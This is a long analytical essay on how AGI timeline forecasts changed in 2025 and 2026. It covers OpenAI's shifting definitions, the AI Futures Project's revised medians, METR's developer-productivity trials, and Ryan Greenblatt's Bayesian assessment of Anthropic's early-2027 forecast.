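Critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its standard for AGI well before October. When Altman said at a conference in December 2024 that AGI could arrive and the world would go on "in mostly the same way", The Verge wrote that OpenAI's definition now seemed less grand than before. It had also heard that the company meant to combine its language models and declare the result AGI. Tegmark made a different charge in August when he suggested that OpenAI was avoiding the word to avoid regulation, since a company that wanted to declare AGI early would need to keep using the word.

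The December remark supports The Verge's version. Within four months, Altman changed his own test for AGI in a way that let OpenAI say it had succeeded, just after a competitor had embarrassed the company. This was a redefinition, but he made it openly, so "quiet" is the wrong word.

The October goals are a better target than AGI because they name one occupation and each has a deadline to the month. Altman also announced them in public, explained why he preferred them and said OpenAI might miss them. Pachocki's argument that AGI has no single moment of arrival is also a serious reason to stop predicting one. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now ran another company, had his own reasons for finding the term misleading. Karpathy, by contrast, was content with the original definition and blamed the people who kept changing it.

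OpenAI's goals were hard to check despite their precise dates. Altman said it was useful to "define what that means", but neither he nor Pachocki did so on the livestream. "Meaningfully accelerate" could mean by 5% or 500%. A "larger research project" could take three weeks or eight months, which is roughly the difference between METR's two trends. They did not name a benchmark, a price limit or how many people could step in to help. The systems would also work inside OpenAI, where outsiders could not watch them.

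In September 2026, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern on time. By then it had also softened its language about the 2028 goal from full automation to a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

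In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that an outside panel would judge whether it had reached AGI, because Microsoft had money at stake. It offered no outside judge for its research goals, which were less vague and which it asked the public to watch.

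## How safety forecasters weighed insider claims in 2025

Most lab leaders kept their AGI dates in 2025 or found reasons to stop giving them. Forecasters motivated by concern about AI's risks spent most of the year moving theirs later. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes a "great timelines contraction" after OpenAI's first reasoning models, followed by a period when timelines "went back out again".

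Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, founders of the AI Futures Project, are the easiest forecasters to follow because the project has published their medians going back to 2018, with their reasons where they could remember them. Both forecast roughly the same event, the arrival of TED-AI.

| Forecaster | When | Median for AGI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 | 2027 | No change since late 2022 |
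| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2028 | A colleague's forecasting argument, and the pretraining slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's view of the year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the model published with *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and METR's developer trial |
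| Lifland | November 2025 | 2035 | Early results of a new model |

Between January and November, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about three years later. If his January date of "2027" means the middle of that year, his median was two and a half years away in January and more than four and a half years away in November. Musk's predicted date had stayed about the same distance away.

These changes were large, but both men had previously made much larger ones toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's 2018 answer on the forecasting site Metaculus implies a median of around 2070. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2035 by mid-2024, so his 2025 revisions only returned him to where he had been about 18 months earlier. Both medians began to move earlier again in 2026.

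### The year in the title of AI 2027

Readers who knew only the title of *AI 2027* could reasonably conclude too early that its forecast had failed. Lifland explained the choice of year in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Daniel Filan. The team wrote a first version in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, but the whole team still considered 2027 the most likely single year or close to it. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of rewriting.

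The year in the title began as one author's median forecast and ended up as roughly the year the team thought most likely. Lifland's median was 2038 when the work started and never matched the title.

Press coverage of the group's next model also mixed up a third number. A forecaster can get a date by running a model once with every uncertain quantity set to its middle value, or by running it thousands of times with random values and finding the date by which AGI has arrived in half of the runs. These two dates can differ by a lot, and neither has to match the forecaster's own estimate after allowing for the model's faults.

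Comparing the title of *AI 2027* with Lifland's median of January 2035 suggests a delay of about eight years, but his median had moved by three and a half years since April 2025, and Kokotajlo's by two and a half. The group is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put a single year in the title and, as it admits, had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### The models behind the medians

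Kokotajlo first revised his forecast six months before GPT-5 came out. He credited the change mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, which they called "benchmarks and gaps". The method is to forecast when AI will reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then add time for each gap between those tasks and the real job, such as working in a huge codebase or without clear feedback. Kokotajlo suspected that the argument persuaded him partly because of "events like the pretraining slowdown".

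The group's second method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. It requires estimating how quickly the horizon will grow and how long it must be before AI can replace human coders. Lifland considers both estimates weak. The growth rate depends on whether the trend bends upwards, and people disagree wildly about the required length.

He argues that an AI will one day beat the best human at tasks of any length. Such a system would have no finite time horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential, which forecasters call superexponential growth. He also thinks that moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while an AI that can manage a 100-year task needs few new ones for a 500-year task.

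Much depends on how quickly the doublings get easier. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less additional training effort than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times the effort of the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...). If each takes just 1% less, the total is a hundred times the first, and growth over the next few years would look like an ordinary exponential. METR's data are not yet sufficient to distinguish these cases, so Lifland set the percentage mostly by intuition.

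In the April 2025 model, Lifland gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. The model's two versions put the median for a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028. Lifland did not fully believe these dates, so he used 2030 instead to allow for mistakes in the framework. He then added a year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 gave about 90% weight to superexponential growth, which on its own should have made its AGI forecast earlier. The group's dates still moved later, mainly because its forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research much less before AI could fully automate coding. *AI 2027* had assumed that by early 2026 AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. With a smaller boost, each generation of AI does less to speed up the next.

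This assumption was also behind much of the disagreement between forecasters. In a June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel bet at even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Replying in the comments, Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay but gave the end of 2028 for the same ability. He thought superhuman coders would arrive early that year and speed up research so much that a discovery he would otherwise expect around 2032 would come a few months after they did. If he was wrong about the speed-up, he had little reason to disagree with Patel.

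The new model also measures progress by inputs, such as computing power and research staff, instead of by calendar year. Lifland expects both inputs to grow more slowly within a few years, because AI companies cannot keep multiplying their spending and staff at the present rate. Patel similarly wrote that the chance of AGI in any given year falls sharply after 2030. A modest delay in the forecast for coding can therefore move a median by several years.

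Lifland also corrected the December model's output by hand. He moved the Automated Coder a year and a half later. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy, he dated AGI a year and a half earlier than the model did. With his settings, this puts AGI around the middle of 2036.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

In July 2025, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The 16 developers in the trial worked regularly on large open-source projects and had spent an average of five years on their project. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI.

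Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could still use ordinary search engines. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own times.

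Because the developers defined every task before the coin toss, AI could not improve the result by producing more code or splitting one job into three, a weakness of earlier studies. The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The estimate also adjusts for how hard each developer expected the task to be.

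| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after finishing | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

On a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and took about 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the data do not fit a large speed-up.

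For insider claims the gap between belief and measurement matters most, because the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report are guesses of the same kind.

The slowdown is narrower evidence. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and reviewers held contributions to a high standard. These conditions all favour an expert working alone. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would not help in this one. METR (2025) had worried that people would draw those conclusions, especially as the organization had just shown that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

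The trial was one of two reasons Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July. He called the result "downlift", the opposite of the uplift that AI should give researchers. The inference was reasonable, because his original model required AI to be speeding up research already, but it held up worst of any part of his 2025 revision.

METR started a second trial in August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported in February 2026 that its results were unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no change. The bigger problem was that the people who benefited most from AI were leaving the sample. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would have taken him 20 hours but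 that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup were likely too low. By then, most of the evidence from July was about tools that developers had replaced.

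### Greenblatt's update and the role of GPT-5

Greenblatt made a more detailed revision in August. In July, a few weeks before GPT-5's release, he had forecast that the model would have a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 45 minutes, slightly below the trend. A result above six hours would have suggested very fast progress, and one below the trend would have been evidence against it. METR's estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, slightly below his forecast.

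Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains a revised forecast of when AI research and development will be fully automated. At the start of the year, the forecast was a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. The revised chances were 15% and 45%.

His reasoning has four steps:

1. METR's horizon had doubled every 135 days or so in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about 210 days. He expected roughly 170 days from then on. GPT-5's horizon would need about five doublings to reach two weeks of work, which puts that milestone around the start of 2028.
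2. At the same rate, AI would take about four years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave this only a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days.
3. From there to the full automation of research engineering would probably take another two years.
4. Automating the rest of AI research might take between three months and a year and a half more.

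The steps add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his overall numbers. They make AGI before 2029 unlikely without a breakthrough.

Greenblatt had expected faster progress in 2025. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and he had thought this might produce a time horizon of about eight hours by August. It didn't, even though the companies had also completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Steady progress did make it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4, which was a reason to move his dates earlier, but he gave this less weight than the shortfall.

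Greenblatt's biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo was about how likely growth in AI's time horizon was to speed up. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that the horizon would start doubling twice as fast before AI could reliably handle month-long tasks, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. Greenblatt also thought AI was further from becoming an automated engineer. Kokotajlo still endorsed the direction of the post and gave the end of 2029 as his own median.

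In the comments on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, a reader asked whether he was making too much of one model. Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write it down.

The dates support him, since Kokotajlo had made his first revision in February and Lifland his in July, before GPT-5 came out in August. GPT-5 still mattered as the last of several releases that might have shown a leap and had not. Greenblatt also took its apparently modest pretraining as a sign that OpenAI expected little from larger models. Had GPT-5 scored eight hours, he would probably have moved his dates earlier. But nobody in this group treated it as proof that progress had stalled.

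### Replies to the stall claim

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". In early September the New York Times published an essay in which Gary Marcus called the prospect of AGI by 2027 remote and said GPT-5 showed that progress from scaling had slowed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Krishnan in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He argued that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had hidden how far the technology had come. He also pointed out that a few months without AGI tell us little about the next few years, and compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is growing and concludes in 1911 that the danger has passed.

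He also pointed out that Marcus, one of the best known sceptics, put AGI eight to 15 years away, between 2033 and 2040. Most readers of the Times would have missed this. Two months later Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2035. The two dates were much the same, but Marcus's essay left readers believing that the danger was remote.

Zvi rejected the claim that progress had stalled, but he also doubted the insiders' dates. On 31 August Jack Clark of Anthropic, asked whether the company had changed its mind, said things were "pretty well on track" for powerful AI, "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027". Zvi said he would be very surprised if that happened. He was also surprised that Clark had not moved his date after Amodei's forecast about AI-written code fell short, so he gave Anthropic's projections less weight, mainly on how quickly people adopt AI.

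Commenting on the same post, the researcher Thane Ruthenis, who was worried about AI, accepted that it was improving rapidly but wrote that he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". He still saw about a 20% chance that language models would become transformative or catastrophic.

### What insiders could know

The most obvious advantage of working at a lab is seeing models early. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model, which it said was not GPT-5, had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by GPT-5, released three weeks later, was therefore judging it by a product that lagged behind the company's best work. Forecasters disagreed about how much skill at proofs would help with ordinary software work, while OpenAI's staff could test the model on that work.

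Insiders also know how much computing power the next training run will use, and can estimate from smaller experiments how much it will improve the model. A lab can train a series of small models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and extrapolate from the results. Outsiders had no such data in early 2025. Amodei's forecast depended on whether reinforcement learning would keep improving models, so such data was probably the most valuable private information he could have had.

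An insider's private knowledge would tell him more about 2025 than about 2027. Labs compete for customers and investors, which makes it hard to keep a much better model secret for long, so insiders' head start on the public is usually only months. An insider has a better idea of where the trend is now, but he has to extrapolate like everyone else to say where it will be in two years.

Satya Nadella's comments count against the view that the private evidence was overwhelming. As chief executive of Microsoft, he had far better access to OpenAI's technology than the public did, yet in early 2025 he sounded sceptical that language models would soon transform the economy. Perhaps he was just hard to convince, but nothing OpenAI had shown him seems to have persuaded him.

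### What insiders had to gain

Predicting an early date for AGI helps lab leaders raise money, hire researchers who want to work on something historic, and persuade governments to act. These incentives are a fair reason to be wary of their forecasts. Still, the leaders are more like car makers predicting how fast cars will be in five years than tobacco companies describing the safety of tobacco, because they know a great deal about the technology even though they have reasons to exaggerate.

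Lab insiders' forecasts can skew early without anyone lying, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI lab, and once there they spend their days with others who agree. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and 2027 by the end of that year. He may have seen something convincing or picked up his colleagues' views. His median stayed at 2027 until early 2025, by which time he had left OpenAI.

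In 2021, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who already expected AGI soon. In 2024, his own median forecast fell from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI earlier than he did.

Critics also asked whether the insiders' dates were moving later. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In January 2025 he again gave two to three years, but for AI better than almost all humans at almost everything. Because the second system is much more capable, the repeated estimate is weaker evidence of a slipping date than it would be if both forecasts described the same system. He could reasonably say that the first forecast had come true, or nearly.

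Forecasters without these incentives had a poor record of their own. In a 2022 exercise, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting political and other events) put AGI in 2081, and the group badly underestimated how much computing power AI companies would use. AI academics surveyed in 2023 thought AI would not write simple Python programs until 2025, although it probably already could at the time of the survey. These forecasters erred on the late side, while insiders erred on the early side, which is a reason to consider both groups' forecasts without fully trusting either.

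### The revenue projections

The companies' revenue forecasts to investors were hard to reconcile with their AGI dates. In early 2025 OpenAI reportedly projected revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, and Anthropic projected about $34.5 billion in 2027. Anthropic's figure was about a seventh of Microsoft's annual revenue at the time, which was about $250 billion. A company that expects to have a "country of geniuses" in its data centres by early 2027 might be expected to project more revenue for that year.

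Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was among those who thought the two sets of numbers could be consistent. Sales usually lag behind what AI can do, because customers take time to adopt new tools. A lab that had built an excellent AI researcher might also use most of its computing power to improve its own models, and earn little until later. Todd found OpenAI's 2029 figure harder to explain, and suggested that the company thought investors would not believe a higher one.

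That explanation is weak because it requires believing OpenAI when it says AGI is near and disbelieving the projections it gives investors, which suggest otherwise. Projections for investors tend to be more careful than podcast remarks, because investors can complain about them. The simplest reading is that the companies considered a very early AGI possible but did not expect it when planning their business. This is close to the 25% reading of Anthropic's wording.

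### How far an insider's word should move a forecast

A worked example shows how these arguments combine. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any forecaster.

Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by some early date. The head of a lab announces that it will. If the date is right, there is a 90% chance that he would have made such an announcement. If it is wrong, he has money to raise and may sincerely believe it anyway, so there is still a 70% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

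0.25 × 0.9 ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 0.225 ÷ 0.75 = 30%

The announcement raises the probability by five percentage points. The same announcement from someone with little to gain would raise it much more. If that person would make a false announcement only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 50%.

With the original numbers, a lab head who declined to give an early date would change your estimate more than the announcement did, lowering it from 25% to 10%, because lab heads usually do give one. By this logic, Hassabis's window of 2030 to 2035 was stronger evidence than Amodei's date, because Hassabis had similar incentives but gave a later forecast.

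Additional insider announcements add less evidence than they seem to, because lab leaders read the same benchmark results, hire from the same pool and react to one another. Three announcements would raise the estimate from 25% to about 41% if they were independent, but the second and third mostly repeat the first.

The safety forecasters did not publish a calculation like this, but they acted as if insider claims deserved little weight. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all pushed their dates back while Anthropic was reaffirming its own, and in November Greenblatt argued against the early-2027 date based on what AI would have to achieve by then. He had also said that whether the median is six years away or 15 makes little difference to what people should do now, but that a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance of fully automated AI research within three years should change their plans substantially.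 On the numbers above, a lab leader's word alone cannot produce a rise that large.

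## November 2025: a test of Anthropic's early-2027 date

On 3 November 2025 Redwood Research published Greenblatt's long examination of Anthropic's forecast. He gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. But he thought AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society was badly underprepared for it. He gave Anthropic some credit for making an official forecast at all. He knew of nobody at the company besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many employees expected it only somewhat later.

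### Three abilities and a deadline

Greenblatt inferred the three abilities (automating AI research, other scientific research and remote office work) from Amodei's description, and he asked readers to correct him if he had misread it. In AI research, he would still let people occasionally settle a trade-off between priorities, and he would not fail the AI for being unable to collect data from the physical world. He also did not require enough copies of the AI to do every laboratory's work at once.

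Whether the forecast implies these abilities depends on how it is read. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could describe a single brilliant mind, without the variety of thinking found in a large company. Such an AI might do any one job and still need many people to help it run a laboratory. Greenblatt rejected this reading because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses". His reading makes the forecast harder to meet, and someone defending the forecast in 2027 could reasonably argue for the weaker one.

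His rule for July 2027 is that the forecast is clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of any of the three. Taken literally, this is lenient, because a system that could automate AI research but not most office work would neither confirm nor clearly refute the forecast.

He expected AI research to be the easiest area to judge because AI companies would automate their own research as soon as they could, and their employees would notice. Evidence from other workplaces could take longer because the AI would first have to learn how each one operates. Outsiders might also have to wait if a company kept its best model to itself, but he expected strong public evidence fairly soon anyway.

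### Working backwards from March 2027

A forecast that nobody can check until July 2027 is little help to people making plans in 2026. Greenblatt wanted earlier checkpoints, ideally events that Anthropic expected and he did not. Apart from Amodei's claims about AI-written code, he could find none, so he constructed a timeline on Anthropic's behalf, assuming fairly smooth progress and that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027.

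This is meant to be a typical path, given Anthropic's date. If the company put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 above 50%, some of that probability had to fall on earlier dates. Greenblatt thought Anthropic should have given more than a 25% chance to powerful AI arriving before October 2026, which was 11 months away.

He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, because he understood Amodei to expect something similar, with AI greatly speeding up AI research. In that scenario, AI reaches the level he equates with powerful AI in September 2027, six months after the date he was testing. He also judged that real AI was about four months behind the scenario, so that October 2025 matched its June 2025. From June 2025 to September 2027 is 27 months, and ten of them had to go:

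(27 − 10) ÷ 27 = 17 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6

Every step in the scenario therefore had to happen in about 60% of the original time. The six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI shrank to about three and a half, which put the full automation of research engineering near the end of 2026. He dated the earlier steps partly by judgement rather than by the ratio alone, so those dates are less exact.

One of Greenblatt's two measures of progress along the path was how much AI speeds up engineering. A speed-up of 1.8 times means that AI is as valuable to the company as having all its engineers think, type and talk 1.8 times as fast, in design and meetings as well as coding.

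He also halved METR's time horizons to estimate the length of task that AI could complete inside an AI company, which gave about 1.5 hours for October 2025. The tasks were engineering jobs picked at random within the company, timed by how long they would take an engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. Anyone could test the path by halving METR's later results. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he estimated that METR's horizons were two or three times as long as those inside a company, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Halving was therefore a reasonable guess, if slightly generous to AI.

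His own forecast for the next year or two was about three to four times slower than the path. He told a commenter that he expected horizons to double roughly every 5.5 months. The last column of the table shows the task lengths that result from applying that rate to the 1.5-hour starting point.

| Date | Engineers' speed-up on the path | Tasks AI usually completes on the path | What Greenblatt expected |
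|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About 1.5 hours | About 1.5 hours, with a smaller speed-up |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | About 3 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | About 4 hours |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | About 6 hours |
| December 2026 | Research engineering automated | Virtually all research engineering | About 9 hours, with a speed-up of 1.75 times |
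| February 2027 | AI research automated | Virtually all AI research | About 11 hours, with a speed-up of about 2 times |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI finishes training | All three abilities | About 13 hours |

He gave examples for the checkpoints. On this path, by March 2026, engineers write very little code by hand and mostly manage AIs. By June, AI can usually write efficient, production-ready software for running DeepSeek's V3 model on Amazon's Trainium chips. By September, it can do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management, though it still fails many tasks that the best engineers finish in a week. In October or November, it can rewrite the compiler for the Rust language from scratch.

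On this path, the typical task grows from one working day to ten between March and June, which is more than three doublings in three months. Greenblatt noted that horizons would have to double in less than a month, and that this would have to happen before AI had doubled the pace of AI research. The fastest recent trend in METR's data was one doubling every 109 days.

He warned that the speed-up figures would be hard to check, and he was right. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate of the coding speed-up was 2 times. METR's second trial had pointed to 1.04 to 1.2 times, while an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4 times. The path's figure for June 2026, almost 3 times, is between these estimates.

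### Why he gave it 6%

Greenblatt argued mainly from the trend in METR's data, which pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Halving the 16 hours gives eight, so AI would succeed about half the time on a day's work at an AI company. Meeting Anthropic's early-2027 date would require AI to do all the research engineering by then, and an AI that fails one in five three-hour tasks is a long way from that.

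Other evidence supported the same conclusion. He thought AI would need another year or more to reach top scores on coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which are much easier than real engineering at an AI company. He thought full automation was unlikely to follow within a year of those scores and could plausibly take a few years.

One way to get an early date is to extend the trend until AI can reliably do tasks that take several months, then assume that powerful AI follows shortly afterwards. Greenblatt treated the result as a rough earliest date, for three reasons:

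- METR compares AI with good engineers, and full automation means beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.
- Some skills that matter little in most tasks will probably be hard to teach, and an AI that lacks them cannot replace engineers completely.
- One to four years might pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI, which must also be able to do most other kinds of remote work.

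He did not derive the 6% from a formula, but his other numbers allow a rough check. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. If powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 only after that speed-up, the 6% would imply a 40% chance of getting from the speed-up to powerful AI within about six months. That is high, given that he thought the last step alone might take years.

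This is partly because Greenblatt had already given some weight to the views of people with very early dates, including Amodei. Based only on his own reading of the trends, he would presumably have estimated less than 6%.

### Objections to the trend argument

Greenblatt responded to several arguments that progress would be faster than the trend. The most obvious is that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all the engineering. He agreed, but thought the large gains would come later. Even engineers working ten times as fast might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster, because research also depends on ideas and computing power for experiments. If smaller speed-ups help in proportion, making engineers three times as fast would speed up progress by about 30%. That would cut a doubling time of 5.5 months to a little over four, but the path requires less than one month.

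Another objection is that companies had not yet scaled up reinforcement learning properly and might work out how in early 2026. Greenblatt argued against this in a separate post. He had expected such a jump himself in 2025, and it had not come.

Some people, including Lifland, also expected the time horizon itself to grow faster than an exponential. For engineering to be fully automated by the end of 2026, that acceleration would have to take hold almost completely within the next two doublings, as horizons grew from about two hours to eight. Greenblatt thought a curve like this could fit the historical data, but only with contrived settings. This answer needed more revision than any of his others. Writing for Redwood Research in 2026, he concluded that acceleration had already begun, somewhat earlier than he had expected, on large software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check.

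A sudden breakthrough could also break the trend, but Greenblatt thought that breakthroughs of that size come about once every ten years. One commenter replied that the field now has far more researchers, with AI to help them, and suggested one every four to six years. At a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months to March 2027 would be about 12% by Greenblatt's estimate and about 23% by the commenter's. Greenblatt countered that progress in a bigger field is the sum of more discoveries, so a single one is less likely to stand out. Either way, researchers would also have to put the breakthrough to use within months.

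He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do software engineering on its own, and he considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first model that could do it a little. By late 2025 AI was fairly good at it. Scores on every specific benchmark looked likely to reach their limit within a year or two, and companies had not yet tried hard to make AI good at long tasks. Given all this, someone could reasonably think another 18 months would be enough to automate engineering.

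Greenblatt accepted part of this. He agreed that the time horizon was a new measure, that people had used its trend to make predictions for only a short time, and that the long version of the trend relied on models that could barely do the work. He therefore became less certain and gave more weight to very fast progress, which is why he put 15% on a tenfold speed-up. But he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI had automated all of engineering by the end of 2026.

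### Replies in the comments

The best challenge to his figures came from a commenter who argued that horizons were doubling every 3.45 months, citing OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem and need to solve about five of the six for gold, so the commenter inferred that the model had an 80% horizon of at least 90 minutes. OpenAI staff had suggested that a public model with the same ability would arrive around the end of 2025. The faster trend predicted a horizon of 98 minutes for that December.

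Contest mathematics is a weak guide to software work, but the commenter was right about the speed. In 2026 Greenblatt himself put the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months. Even that faster rate falls short of Anthropic's path. Starting from 1.5 hours, it gives about 25 hours, or three days' work, by December 2026, when the path has AI doing all the research engineering.

Another commenter checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating how likely a run of successes is to continue. If METR's trend had held for six years, the rule gives a chance of 7/8 that it holds for a seventh, and 8/9 for an eighth if it survives the seventh. The chance that it holds for both years is

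7/8 × 8/9 = 7/9 ≈ 78%

That leaves 22% for a break, and about half of that, 11%, for a break upwards. The commenter found this consistent with Greenblatt's estimate, since only some upward breaks would be large enough. But Anthropic's path would require an enormous break, and for 6% to be right, more than half of upward breaks would have to be that large. The calculation therefore suggests that 6% is too high.

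More computing power was the most concrete reason anyone gave for faster progress. Anthropic was due to have a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips in late 2026, enough to train and run much larger models. The commenter who raised this also pointed out that the largest training systems in the industry had grown about twelvefold every two years since 2022. The new chips would continue that growth, so the trend probably already included much of their effect.

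Others doubted that Anthropic still believed its date. One called it a slightly stale "company line" that nobody had officially withdrawn, and expected the company to revise it or quietly drop it. One reader on Redwood's site thought Greenblatt was too optimistic and expected progress to level off by the end of 2025. Greenblatt's results with newer models in early 2026 showed that it had not.

### What he would conclude from 2026

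Greenblatt set out in advance how he would react to different outcomes. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later and become less confident that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029, but more confident that current methods could lead to powerful AI within 15 years. He thought Anthropic should then admit its mistake and rely more on trends. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

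By spring 2026 he had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

He also said that if the path still held in June 2026, with engineers about three times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take several weeks, he would put the chance of powerful AI at perhaps 15% by early 2027 and at 50% by the start of 2031. He said he had thought less carefully about these figures than about his others.

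The 15% is surprisingly low compared with his starting estimate of 6%. If powerful AI could arrive on time only by way of the June checkpoint, the two figures would imply a 40% chance of reaching that checkpoint, and he plainly thought the chance was much lower. Most of his 6% must therefore have come from the possibility of a sudden breakthrough later in the year, which fits his remark that such an early date would probably need one. So missing the June checkpoint would be strong evidence against smooth progress to powerful AI by March 2027, but much weaker evidence against a late breakthrough.

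### How much a hit or a miss would show

The result in July 2027 will tell people something about whose forecasts to trust, though less than they may expect. Suppose you begin with even odds between two forecasters, Anthropic at 50% and Greenblatt at 6%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, Anthropic gave that outcome a 50% chance and Greenblatt gave it 94%. Your confidence in Greenblatt should become

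0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.50) ≈ 65%

That makes the odds about 65 to 35 in his favour. If powerful AI does arrive in time, Anthropic gave that outcome 50% and Greenblatt only 6%, so your confidence in Anthropic should become

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.06) ≈ 89%

Someone who began with even odds between Anthropic's forecast and Greenblatt's should move to about 89 to 11 in Anthropic's favour after a hit. A hit would shift the odds much more than a miss, because Greenblatt considered a hit very unlikely, while a miss would surprise neither of them. Before the result, that person should expect a miss with 72% probability.

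The result also depends on which probability Anthropic had in mind, which its wording left unclear.

| Probability Anthropic meant | Odds after a miss, Greenblatt to Anthropic | Odds after a hit, Anthropic to Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56 to 44 | 81 to 19 |
| 50% | 65 to 35 | 89 to 11 |
| 90% | 90 to 10 | 94 to 6 |

If Anthropic meant a 25% chance, which fits most of what Amodei said in early 2025, a miss would be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Greenblatt similarly wrote that a miss alone should not change anyone's mind too much, but that the people who made the forecast would need to admit the error and adjust.

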